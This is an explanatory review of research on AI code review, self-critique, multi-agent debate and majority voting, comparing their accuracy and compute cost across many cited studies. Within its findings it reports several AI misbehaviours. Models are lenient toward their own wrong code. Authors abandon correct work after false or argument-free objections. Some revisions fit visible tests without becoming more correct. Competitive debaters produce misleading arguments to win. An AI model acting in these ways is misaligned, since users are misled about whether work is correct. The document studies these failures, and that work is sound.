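Being able to run code made surprisingly little difference. The reviewers' own tests ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, and counting only those reviews changed no rate by more than two points. The problem was probably poor tests. In a related experiment, four models wrote tests from a request's specification alone. The developers' correct implementation passed all of a model's tests only 30% to 56% of the time, so a reviewer that relies on tests like these will reject good code.

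The wrong implementations were also unusually hard to catch. Their authors had already declared them finished, and the agents ran tests before 97% of all submissions, so most of the errors were ones the author's own checks had missed. These are natural errors, which Tsui's small models also rarely caught.

Some of the "wrong" labels are doubtful. Cuadron and Gupta had judge models examine 4,787 failed requests from the benchmark, and the judges attributed 795 (17%) to a hidden test that was stricter than the written request or contradicted it. A reviewer would be right to accept an implementation that failed for this reason. But a label error rate of about 17% would not explain why most reviewers accepted 77% or more of the implementations labeled "wrong".

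### Their own work and other models'

The GPT models were much more lenient with their own code than with other models' code, although nothing identified it as theirs. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations, but 37% to 52% of those written by other models. Each also rejected 14% to 34% of its own correct implementations, but 45% to 61% of those written by other models.

Both differences are about 30 points, so the GPT models were more willing to approve their own code whether or not it worked. When they reviewed another model's code, they let fewer errors through but also rejected far more correct code.

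Cuadron and Gupta found that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of those written by other models. The gap was about 5 points for Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, and there was no clear difference for the remaining four models.

Self-attribution bias can't explain these gaps, because it needs a conversation that presents the work as the judge's own. A more likely reason is that a model interprets an ambiguous request the same way when it writes and when it reviews. It then approves code that follows its interpretation and rejects code that follows another, even if the user wanted the other. The many correct implementations that failed the models' own tests fit this explanation. But the requests also differed between authors, so some of the gap may come from the tasks.

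### Finding a known bug

Yang, He and colleagues reported a much more favourable result in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026). Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 changes to 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later fixed. In half of the changes, a human reviewer caught the bug before the change was merged. In the other half, the bug came to light after the merge, and the researchers traced it back to the change that introduced it.

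The review agent receives the project, the change and its description, but isn't told that there is a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three judge models decide by majority vote whether any finding matches the known bug.

Claude Opus 5's top five findings covered 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those discovered later. Its reviews cost an average of $2.97 and took about ten minutes per change.

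But the same Claude Opus 5 accepted 88.9% of the wrong implementations in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ in several ways.

Every change in CRBugBench has a bug, and the score measures only whether the agent found it. Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per change. Five counted, and four of those could be false without lowering the score. When only its first finding counted, it scored about 42%. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers instead had to give one verdict on the whole implementation, and half of the implementations were correct. A reviewer can also find a real problem and still accept the code, as Rajasekaran's evaluator did at first.

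The bugs also came from different sources. People had noticed every bug in CRBugBench, and people must have written many of the changes, since they date back as far as 2015. The errors in the other experiment were ones a coding agent had just missed in its own work.

Open-source projects may also be easier for models because such projects can appear in the models' training data. Yang and colleagues built 800 more tasks from two large private repositories at one company, and the agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on these tasks. Only 23% of the bugs in the private repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of the project, other files or a running program. The smaller share of visible bugs accounted for about a fifth of the drop.

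Across six leading models, the agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but diagnosed the bug in only 56.2%. They spent only about 8% of their steps running code.

The author's description sometimes misled the reviewing models. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because the description and a code comment both stated what the condition was supposed to do. A reviewer can therefore rely too heavily on claims that come with the work, even in a new session.

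### More reviewers on the same change

Yang and colleagues also tried several ways of adding agents to a review by GPT-5.6 Sol. The percentages and costs below are averages over the two halves of the benchmark.

| Review | Known bugs in the top five findings | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 57% | $1.77 |
| One review, with a prompt that asks for a fuller list | 63% | $1.59 |
| One review, then a second agent that improves it | 60% | $3.62 |
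| Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, combined | 61% | $6.31 |
| Three reviews by different models, combined | 60% | $6.24 |

Asking for a fuller list of findings helped more than adding agents, and it cost slightly less than the original review. The standard prompt had limited the agent to important findings, so it may have left out real bugs it had noticed. The same change made no difference for Claude Opus 5, which already reported more.

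The last two rows come close to isolating the value of using different models. The mixed group consisted of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had similar scores when each reviewed alone, so differences in ability can't have hidden much of any benefit from mixing them. The mixed group found no more of the known bugs than three reviews by the same model. One possible reason is that the agent that combined the three reviews into one list dropped findings that only one reviewer had made.

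## From objection to revision

An author that finds a flaw in its own work can fix it right away. An attacker's objection first has to reach the author, and then someone has to decide whether it is right and change the work. A real finding can disappear after a reviewer reports it, as may have happened when one agent merged three code reviews into a single list.

Suppose an attacker raises two objections to the working-days function. The first is that the loop stops before the end date, which is true. The second is that `day.weekday() < 5` leaves out Friday because Friday is day 5. Python numbers Monday as 0 and Friday as 4, so this is false, but it seems plausible because it would also explain why the function returns 4 for Monday to Friday. If the author accepts the second objection and writes `<= 5`, the function counts Saturdays as working days and still returns 4 for Monday to Friday.

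Authoring models often miss true objections too. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed agent runs contained something that contradicted the error before they failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it.

### Correct objections that change nothing

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, measured what happens to objections inside teams of agents. The agents all ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and worked on 4,181 competition maths problems in ten tiers of difficulty. There were two kinds of team and a single agent for comparison:

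- The single agent solves each problem alone.
- In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer approves the answer or sends it back with criticism.
- In the peer group, three agents discuss the problem and share one current answer. Any of them can propose a replacement, and all three must approve an answer before the group submits it.

Each could submit up to three answers per problem. After a wrong answer, a checker with access to the solution reported the failure and gave a hint.

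On the two easiest tiers, the teams beat the single agent by at most about 2 percentage points. On tiers 6 to 9, the pipeline gained about 10 to 16 points and the peer group about 14 to 20. These gains don't measure the value of criticism alone, because the pipeline generated about eight times as many tokens as the single agent and the peer group about thirteen times as many.

The pipeline's reviewer was more precise. When it objected, the answer was wrong 86% of the time, compared with 64% in the peer group. But the pipeline usually kept the wrong answer even after the reviewer objected.

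| Design | Problems solved | Wrong answers changed after an objection | Wrong answers made right after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 78.8% | | |
| Pipeline | 85.2% | 33.6% | 5.1% |
| Pipeline with forced acknowledgement | 82.5% | 20.0% | 3.2% |
| Pipeline with criticism in the working context | 86.3% | 24.7% | 4.4% |
| Peer group | 89.2% | 93.5% | 28.6% |

Ignored objections explain only part of the gap between the teams. When the pipeline did change a wrong answer, the new answer was right 15.1% of the time, compared with 30.6% in the peer group. If the pipeline had changed wrong answers as often as the peer group did but kept its own success rate, it would have corrected about 14% of them (0.935 × 0.151), half the peer group's figure.

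The study also counts an objection as useful whenever the answer was wrong, even if the reviewer misdiagnosed the error. One problem asked for the largest starting value that keeps a sequence bounded, and the executor answered 1. The reviewer correctly objected that slightly larger values also work, but the pipeline still submitted 1, apparently because it had used up the two rounds of review allowed per attempt. The reviewer's proposed answer, √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹), was also wrong, because it is very slightly less than the correct answer, 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰.

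Yang and colleagues then changed how the executor received criticism. In one variant, the executor had to begin its reply by acknowledging the reviewer's points, which it could do without changing its answer. It changed wrong answers less often than before, and accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

The other variant put the criticism in the executor's main working context, next to the current answer, instead of in a separate advice field. Accuracy was 3.8 points higher than with forced acknowledgement, but only 1.1 points higher than in the ordinary pipeline. The executor also changed wrong answers after an objection less often than in the ordinary pipeline, so the gain may not have come from greater attention to objections. One possible explanation is that this variant solved more problems before a dispute arose and left only harder ones. The ordinary pipeline reached the same accuracy, 86.3%, when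 given more rounds of review.

The variants used the same model, problems and number of rounds, so they are reasonable evidence that the way criticism is delivered affects accuracy. The comparison between the pipeline and the peer group is weaker evidence of this, because the two teams also differed in prompts, memory, discussion and approval rules.

Acting on more objections can also spoil right answers. When a reviewer wrongly objected to a right answer, the answer stayed right 92% of the time in the pipeline but only 71% of the time in the peer group. The net gain from review within an attempt, after subtracting spoiled answers, was 5.8 points in the pipeline and 6.7 in the peer group. Since these gains are close, much of the peer group's lead probably came from better answers before review began.

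The order reversed with a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, on 835 of the problems. The peer group still changed far more wrong answers after an objection (74% against 9%), but it solved 58.7% of the problems, compared with 65.6% for the pipeline and 60.5% for the single agent.

### Accepting an objection and still failing

An author may also try to act on a sound objection and fail. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Accuracy usually stopped rising after a few attempts. Another model classified the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never corrected, and attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the test, to Sonnet's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. This category doesn't distinguish rejecting the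 feedback from being unable to apply it.

More recent models seem to make better use of feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 89% of the problems in realistic conversations when it received the user's feedback and 70% when it did not. A second attempt alone may therefore account for much of the apparent success of an objection.

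### Obeying a false objection

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured the damage that false objections can do. They took 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. The authoring models then revised their responses, with or without a report from a judge.

| What the author received | Requirements met after revision |
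|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% |
| Report from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| Instruction to revise, with no report | 87% |
| Report from a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| A program's exact list of failed requirements | 90% |

The authors fixed 98 requirements and broke 56 when they revised without a report. When they had the report from the judge that hadn't seen the instructions, they fixed 90 and broke 331, although they still had the instructions and could have checked every objection against them. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331. The authors broke the other 146, which the judge hadn't mentioned, while editing something else.

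This is an extreme case of giving an attacker only the work, because almost everything that made a response right or wrong was in the instructions. But hiding only the requirements and letting the judge see the rest of the user's request did nearly as much damage.

Authoring models also give way to challenges that contain no argument, as the FlipFlop experiment showed. Telling them to stand firm is a poor remedy. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) found that Gemini models given stronger instructions of this kind resisted more mistaken hints but also rejected more valid ones.

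Bui instead had the model write down its main claims, the evidence for each and its confidence before it read the objection. If the model had recorded that it was confident in a claim and the objection was vague, it kept the work and asked which case had failed. If the objection was specific, it checked before changing anything.

In a test of five Gemini models on 20 reports and calculations, the models spoiled 41 of 75 sound drafts after mistaken criticism. When they wrote the record before reading the criticism, they spoiled only 9, and they still corrected 23 of 25 flawed drafts, compared with 24 without the record. When they wrote the same record after reading the criticism, they spoiled 34, so the timing mattered more than the writing. Bui also tested code, using hidden tests to check whether each complaint was valid. Gemini 3.5 Flash broke requirements that the code had met after 17%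 of mistaken complaints without a record and 4% with one.

The mistaken criticism in these experiments was usually a brief objection from a simulated user. An attacker's detailed but wrong argument, like the one about Friday, may be harder to resist. A record can also make a mistake harder to correct. If the author has written "the loop includes the last day" with high confidence but hasn't tested it, it may rely on that entry to dismiss a correct objection.

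### Letting the author answer back

Letting the author reply can filter out bad objections before anyone acts on them. *DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for weaknesses in research papers. Several reviewer agents each apply one criterion, such as whether the experiments are complete. An author agent then answers each objection separately, citing evidence from the paper, and the two sides can argue for up to three rounds. The system discards objections whose combined score for validity and evidence is too low.

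About 40% of the objections survived. For one paper on language models for antibodies, the number fell from 36 to 14. One discarded objection was that the researchers had not tried other training objectives. The author agent answered it by pointing to the paper's own justification and experiments.

Zou and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time. They scored each version by how well the weaknesses it reported matched human criticisms that conference area chairs had judged valid. Removing the author's reply lowered F1 the most, from 50.2 to 45.2. Removing the agent that chose criteria for each paper, or the step that ranked objections by severity, each lowered F1 by less than 2 points.

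This is good evidence that a defence can filter criticism, but the "author" was defending papers that people had written. A model defending its own work might be less fair, given the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured. The experiment also didn't include a neutral agent that checked each objection against the paper, which might have removed as many bad objections. The filter also let through many excessive demands. Of the system's errors that three doctoral students examined, 71% were plausible requests for work beyond the paper's scope.

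### Who settles the dispute

The simplest arrangement is to let the author decide which objections to accept. The author knows why it made its choices and can explain what it rejects. In the research system described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a critic raised 21 to 26 points per run. The authoring agents adopted most of them, checked the earlier work that the critic cited, and recorded the points they declined. A user can check this record for good objections that the author dismissed, but the decision still depends on the author's judgement.

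If the attacker rewrites the work, the author can't ignore its objections, but also has no chance to correct false ones. When Codex rewrote Claude's programs this way, it broke 13 that had worked.

A third instance can compare the old version with the new one without knowing which is which. SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT (2026), in *Autoreason*, tested a loop of this kind, with a fresh session for every role:

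1. A critic lists problems in the current version but proposes no fixes.
2. A second agent revises the work in response.
3. A third combines the current version and the revision.
4. A panel of three judges ranks the versions under random labels, giving 3, 2 and 1 points.

The version with the most points goes into the next round, and ties go to the unchanged version. The loop stops when the unchanged version wins twice in a row. A false objection can therefore produce a bad revision without damaging the final work, as long as the judges recognise the revision as worse.

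A separate panel of seven judges compared the final results on five writing tasks. This method averaged 27.8 points out of 35, while 15 rounds of ordinary critique and revision averaged 22.4. The method won three of the tasks and ordinary critique won the other two. After a single round, the method scored below ordinary critique, so its benefit came from preventing damage over many rounds. All the judges were language models, and the full procedure took roughly 60 to 150 model calls per task, compared with about 15 for a simpler loop.

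The results on programming problems were more objective. With Claude Haiku 3.5 as author, the method solved 40% of the problems on hidden tests, while choosing the best of six independent attempts solved 31% with the same amount of computing. With the stronger Haiku 4.5, every method solved 60%. The method still raised Haiku 4.5's score on the visible tests by 4 points, so some revisions fitted those tests without making the programs more correct.

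Blind judges can also prefer a version that reads well over one that works. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a judge that saw only text compared research ideas that scientists had carried out with a model's untested rewrites of them. It rated the rewrite higher in 10 of 26 pairs. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment on code, none of the ten reviewers could reliably tell correct implementations from wrong ones, but they judged each implementation separately and might have done better with both versions side by side.

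A test is the best way to settle an objection when both sides accept what it should return. In the instruction-following experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the exact list of failed requirements gave the best result. On arithmetic and factual questions, authoring models that got feedback from an answer key didn't change any right answers to wrong ones. For the working-days function, a run from Monday to Friday exposes the false objection, because changing the weekday condition still gives 4 while changing the loop gives 5. But the test can't establish that 5 is the right count. The basis for that is the user's request, which says that both dates count, and a model that misread the request would write the wrong expected value into its test.

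### What self-critique avoids and what it hides

In self-critique, the model that raises an objection also makes the revision, so it doesn't have to interpret one from another agent, and no separate field or limit on rounds keeps the objection from reaching it. The model also still has the user's requirements, so it has less reason to raise the kind of false objection raised by the judge that lacked the instructions.

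Having a separate agent attack the work doesn't avoid the difficulty of repairing errors. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten command-line agents nearly always checked their own results. When a check correctly exposed an error, they repaired it only 49% of the time on average. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found the same weakness in self-correction and in debates between agents. In nearly every setting with enough cases to measure, more than half of the answers models gave after noticing an error were also wrong.

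Self-critique can also hide disagreement. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, made this disagreement visible by giving Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answers to the same model in a new call. The model had solved 52 of 100 olympiad problems. As reviewer, it rejected 18 of those right answers. As author, it kept 15 of those 18 and changed the other 3, all of which became wrong. Anyone who saw only the final answers would count just 3 of the reviewer's 18 mistakes and conclude that it was fairly reliable. If the author had changed all 18 answers to wrong ones, accuracy would have ended at 43% instead of 58%.

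gpt-oss-20b, a reviewer from a different model family, rejected only one correct answer. Its objections led to 12 wrong answers being corrected and no correct answers being made wrong. Its false rejection rate was low partly because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and Tanveer counted those as approvals. Final accuracy was 64%, not significantly higher than with the same-model reviewer.

When a model criticises and revises its work in one reply, the user may never learn which objections it considered and dropped. Asking the model to list its objections before revising, with its reason for accepting or rejecting each one, would recover some of this information. The list would still leave out any flaw the model never noticed.

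## Separate agents against other uses of the same computing budget

Criticism by a separate agent takes at least two extra model calls, one for the objections and one for the revision. It can also require far more computing. Rajasekaran's three-agent system cost over 20 times as much as a single agent. The user could instead spend that money on several independent answers and a majority vote, on longer reasoning by the authoring model, or on running a test. Many comparisons leave out these options and compare a team of agents with one answer from one model. If the team does better, either the criticism or the extra computing may explain the improvement.

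*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) sets a fairer standard by requiring a team of agents to beat the best single-agent method with the same total computing budget. The budget counts tokens read as well as tokens written, so a 500-token message from one agent to another uses about 1,000 tokens.

### Several answers and a vote

The simplest alternative to a second agent is self-consistency, a method from Wang and colleagues. The model solves the same problem several times in separate calls, with some randomness, and a program picks the most common final answer. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports the original gain on GSM8K as 17.9 points.

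Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and the user takes the majority vote of three independent answers. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4% without any criticism.

Voting gains less from real samples because they come from the same weights and tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on each of 60 questions and a 40% chance on each of 40 harder ones. Its average is still 70%, but a vote of three gets only 72.4 questions right on average. Voting lowers the score on the harder questions because most samples there are wrong. With hundreds of samples per question, the vote would get nearly all of the 60 right and nearly all of the 40 wrong, for a score of about 60%, compared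 with 70% for a single answer.

With more than two options, the right answer doesn't need a majority, only more votes than any other. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a lower bound for this case. Let *K* be the number of options, *N* the number of independent answers, and Δ the gap in probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. If *N* > *K*/Δ², the vote is right with probability at least

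1 − exp(−*N*(Δ/√*K* − 1/√*N*)²)

With four options and a gap of 0.2, the bound guarantees nothing below about 100 samples, but it guarantees 99% at 1,000. Votes usually do much better than the bound, but they depend on the right answer being the model's most likely one.

### Debate between instances

In multi-agent debate, separate instances exchange answers before they vote. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, mostly used three copies of ChatGPT:

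1. Each copy answers the question alone.
2. Each copy reads the others' solutions and writes an updated answer.
3. The copies repeat the exchange for a second round.

One question described a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy counted 225 gems and another counted 595. After reading the other solution, the first copy corrected its ruby count but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. In the next round, both gave the correct answer, 595.

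On grade-school maths, ChatGPT scored 77% alone, 75% after reflecting on its own answer, 81% with a vote among three copies, and 85% after debate. In some debates every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote over the first answers could not have done. However, the debate generated nine answers and the vote used only three, so the two methods did not have the same computing budget.

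In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) argued that once a model is confident in an answer, it can't produce new ideas by reflecting alone, even if the answer is wrong. They called this "Degeneration-of-Thought" and gave it as a reason to expect debate to beat self-critique. In their design, one debater answers, a second has to disagree, and a judge decides when to stop and which answer to keep.

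One test of debate between agents used 200 arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers. For example, one question asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. The answer is four, but most people say three. GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% with a plain prompt, 27.5% with self-reflection, 29.5% with voting and 37.0% with debate.

This is evidence that debate works better than self-reflection on questions chosen so that the first answer is usually wrong. At 26% accuracy, a critic's harm rate can be almost three times its fix rate before the score drops, so a debater that always disagrees does little damage. The vote may also have been at a disadvantage. Liang and colleagues report a temperature of 0, the least random setting, and if they used it for the vote too, the samples would have been nearly identical.

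### The same number of answers

Huang and colleagues reran Du and colleagues' debate method with the same prompts on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and compared it with a majority vote over the same number of responses.

| Responses from GPT-3.5 | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% after one round |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% after two rounds |

Debate narrowly beat a vote among three independent answers, the comparison Du and colleagues had made, but lost to a vote among nine by 5.2 points. The second round of debate did not improve the score, while adding three more independent answers to the vote gained 2.9 points.

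In a later, broader evaluation, *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with other methods on seven sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded what each method cost. No method was best on every set, but Medprompt, which combines several reasoned answers without debate, did best overall with GPT-3.5.

The design with the compulsory opponent often did worse than its first debater's opening answer. Smit and colleagues blamed the opponent, which had to dispute even correct answers. When they told the debaters to agree 90% of the time, the design went from worst to best on a set of medical exam questions. They had chosen the 90% figure using a subset of those questions, so the size of the gain is doubtful. On the trick arithmetic, more disagreement helped, as one would expect when the obvious answer is wrong.

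Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, ran five debate methods on nine tests with four models, using about six model calls per question. Each method significantly beat a single step-by-step answer in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of model and test. With GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, the single answer scored 80.7%, a majority vote over several answers scored 82.1%, and the debates scored between 67.9% and 80.4%. Adding agents or rounds to the debates rarely changed the outcome.

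One method, AgentVerse, did beat the single answer on HumanEval's programming problems, 85.6% to 78.1%. Its agents could run the programs they wrote, so they had external feedback that the single author lacked.

Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about mixing models. When each turn in a debate went at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, the best debate design averaged 76.7% over the nine tests, against 74.3% and 69.9% when either model debated with itself. They didn't compare the mixed debate with a vote. Averaging their figures over the seven tests with answers that a program can count gives 80.0% for the mixed debate and 80.4% for a vote among GPT-4o-mini's own answers.

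### Why exchanging answers may add nothing

Choi and colleagues compared voting and debate among five agents on seven tests. Averaged over the tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with a vote. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote also took less computation, since it used only the agents' first answers.

With Qwen, the vote's lead over the debate comes from one test, simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. Without that test, both score about 73%. With Llama, the vote still leads by about two points when that test is excluded.

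Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They represent an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. When the agent reads the group's answers, it adds 1 to each answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

Suppose every agent has a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, a belief of 0.7. An agent that reads five answers, including its own, can expect 3.5 of them to be right. Its expected belief after the round is

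(7 + 3.5)/(10 + 5) = 0.7

The agent's belief rises to 0.73 if four answers in a debate are right and falls to 0.60 if only two are. On average it doesn't change, which makes it a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. This result holds whenever the agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. The fix and harm rates in such a debate are exactly at the break-even point.

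Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. This is only weak support for the theory, because average accuracy would also stay flat under any process that happened to correct as many wrong answers as it introduced.

The main question is whether agents evaluate the arguments they read or only count who said what. In the model they only count, so "the loop stops before Friday" has the same influence as "the answer is 4", even though a reader can check the claim about the loop. If agents do check, and sound objections persuade them more often than unsound ones, their average belief in the right answer rises. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proves a version of this for agents whose private critique of the discussion tends to favour the truth, and proposes training agents to critique in this way. *Demystifying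 Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gets the same upward drift when agents report their confidence and are more confident when right.

So criticism can still help under the theorem, but the benefit has to come from the quality of the critics' judgement, because the exchange provides none by itself. Choi and colleagues showed the potential benefit by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds of debate from about 71% to 83%. Users couldn't do this themselves, because it requires already knowing the correct answer.

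### Matching tokens

Giving each method the same number of calls can still favour debate, because each debater reads long messages and may write a longer reply. Several studies from 2026 therefore count tokens instead of calls.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, measured how many tokens each method generated and compared the method with a vote using the same number of tokens. The study tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a subset of MATH. No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method did significantly worse.

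All ten involved a model inspecting its own output. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine scored 3.6 points below the vote on GSM8K and 6.3 points below it on MATH-500. Debate, which Mirzaei ran only on the two smaller models, scored 2.3 to 5.6 points below the vote, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. On this evidence, both self-critique and debate do worse than plain sampling, though the evidence is stronger for self-critique.

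One of Mirzaei's tests isolates the model's judgement. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, then read all eight and chose the one it judged best. Mirzaei compared that choice with the most common answer among the same eight.

| Model | GSM8K, model chooses | GSM8K, count | MATH-500, model chooses | MATH-500, count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 71.3% | 79.3% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
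| 3 billion | 84.0% | 89.3% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7 billion | 90.7% | 92.7% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Using the model's judgement instead of a count lowered scores by up to 17 points at the smaller sizes. At 7 billion parameters, the remaining gap could be due to chance, and the trend suggests that a much stronger model, which Mirzaei didn't test, might do better than choosing by count.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) comes closest to comparing self-critique with exchange between agents. Ten instances of a small model answered each question, revised their answers twice, and then voted. In the debate condition, they read one another's reasoning before revising, while in the isolated condition each saw only its own earlier answer. On hard science, logic and accounting questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.7% with debate and 66.7% with isolated revision. Across three models and two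 tests, debate never scored higher than isolated revision, and it used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. Nearly all of the extra tokens were input.

A further control gave the agents reasoning about unrelated problems. On maths with unusually large numbers, Qwen scored 63.2% with the irrelevant reasoning and 58.8% with relevant reasoning. Debate also made the agents more alike, with 84% agreeing with their group's most common answer, compared with 73% after isolated revision. A vote among agents that have copied one another contains less independent evidence, so discussion can make the vote that follows less reliable. However, these agents had no roles and were not told to attack, and a critic told to find flaws might conform less.

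Two other studies find that debate performs about as well as voting. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate raised the scores of 23 small models by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of four tests, but it had no advantage over a vote among nine samples. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared debate and voting at six equal token budgets and found gaps of less than a point.

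The remaining alternative is longer reasoning, and how much it helps depends on the model. In *Think More or Read More?*, Falcon3-7B scored 81.5% on GSM8K with one long solution and 91.4% with debate. The models tested gained little from the extra length. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, stopped improving after about 280 tokens.

Models trained to reason at length can use more computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and a team of agents the same total number of thinking tokens to answer questions that combine several facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% across four models and two tests, while debate averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the averages were 42.6% and 42.0%. Debate led only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

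Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on one of the tests, scoring 3 to 5 points higher with debate than alone at every budget of 500 tokens or more. It tended to leave much of its token budget unused when working alone, and a prompt that encouraged more analysis usually narrowed the gap.

Tran and Kiela explain the general result with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If *Y* is the right answer, *C* everything the first agent has read and written, and *M* the message it passes on, then

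*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A message can't reveal more about the answer than the material it came from, so an ideal reader of everything would never need a second agent. Real models are not ideal readers. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the input's tokens with random ones, a chain of agents beat the single one. An author anchored on its own mistaken explanation has a similar problem, since the evidence is in its context but it doesn't use it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect self-critique to beat a fresh reviewer in that case.

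### Work without a majority answer

Voting works only when a program can recognise answers as the same. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their programming tests because many different programs can be valid. Choi and colleagues had the same difficulty with summaries, so they reported the best agent's score in each round, which barely changed. Three architects' plans for a database, or three drafts of a long report, have no most common version, and combining their most common parts could produce something incoherent.

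For a short program, a user can run several versions and take a vote on their outputs. If five versions of the working-days function run on the same dates, and four return 5 for Monday to Friday while one returns 4, the version that returned 4 needs checking. Voting fails if the model misreads the request the same way each time. The versions must also accept the same inputs, which is hard to arrange for a large program with many parts.

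When tests can identify a correct program, the user doesn't need a vote to choose among attempts. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) used 216 competitive programming problems to compare repeated independent attempts with agents that work on a solution step by step. Independent attempts solved more problems at the same cost, and also with the same number of calls. Dong and Shigida limit this claim to self-contained algorithmic tasks.

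Critique also takes less compute relative to a second attempt when the work is long. A critic of a maths solution may write as much as the solver did, so about the same compute could have produced another solution. A critic of a 20,000-word design reads it once and writes a page or two, while a second attempt means writing all 20,000 words again and then choosing between the two designs. That choice needs a judge, with the weaknesses that Mirzaei measured in small judges.

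The martingale argument doesn't carry over to such work either. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the argument assumes a fixed list of possible answers, whereas a text can improve by degrees. Criticism could therefore help, but this isn't evidence that it does. The form of the exchange may matter more here. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, found that debaters who compete produce misleading arguments to win, and debaters who seek consensus drop useful disagreements. Agents told to share informative and truthful points detected errors better than either group.

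None of these equal-budget studies measured criticism of a long document or a large program. The case against a second agent is therefore strongest for short questions with one right answer, where users least need a written critique. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that researchers had mostly chosen their debate designs by convention, and it lists benchmarks that account for cost as future work.
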